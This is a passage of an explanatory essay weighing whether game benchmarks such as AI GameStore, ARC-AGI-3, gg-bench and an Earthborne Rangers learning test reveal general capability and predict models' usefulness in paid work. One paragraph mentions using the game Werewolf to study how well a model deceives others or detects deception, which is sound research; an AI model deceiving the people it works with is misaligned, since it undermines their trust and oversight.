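Ying and colleagues make the most ambitious case for games. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, partly to prepare themselves for real challenges, so all the games that people could invent and enjoy would together cover nearly every human skill. They conclude that a system that could learn any of these games as quickly as a person does would have human-like general intelligence.

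Legg and Hutter's definition gives the most weight to simple environments, most of which nobody would want to play. Ying and colleagues would instead weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. Popularity is a sensible guide to what people find interesting and learnable, but less reliable as a guide to what is useful, since a game can also become popular because it is relaxing or hard to put down.

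AI GameStore samples a much narrower range of games than the theory covers. Its 100 games had to be playable in two minutes, with a keyboard and without specialist knowledge. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that most are casual games and say they need longer ones with more planning and social reasoning. Results on such games can't show whether a model could run a project for a month.

Even a perfect sample of games might not show how well a machine would do at other tasks. In people, skills tend to go together, so someone who quickly masters many unfamiliar games will probably learn other things quickly too. Deep Blue showed that a machine can excel at a game without having other skills, and language models can be weak at games but strong at other work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 despite its 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks, so anyone who had judged it by the games alone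 would have badly underestimated its value to a programmer.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how well language models' game scores predict their performance in paid work. Li and colleagues report correlations only between the parts of their own score. A useful study would need to compare models released at about the same time. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores from several years would show a strong correlation between nearly any two tests. The study would also need to use the same harness throughout, given how much the harness affected results on ARC-AGI-3.

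Existing results hint that game scores measure something broader than skill at particular games. Reasoning models clearly beat other models in both gg-bench, which uses turn-based games for two players, and GVGAI-LLM, which uses arcade games. Developers had trained the reasoning models largely on problems such as mathematics and programming. But similar results on two game suites are not evidence of how well models do office work.

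Kelly makes a more practical argument for Werewolf. The game exercises the communication and negotiation skills an assistant needs to work with people, and it lets researchers study, without real consequences, how well a model deceives others or detects deception. Its use for studying deception doesn't depend on whether it predicts job performance.

Games can also test whether a model improves with practice, which matters in most jobs. Epoch AI had models play part of the board game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. It gave them the rulebook, encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes, and set them the goal of doing well in the last fifth of the games. People take two to four hours to play one game and may need dozens of games to master it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out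 of 21.

This result reveals a weakness that most work-like tests would miss, because they start each task from scratch. But it may not apply to the newest models, since all three models came out before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models. The models in gg-bench, AI GameStore and BALROG are older still.
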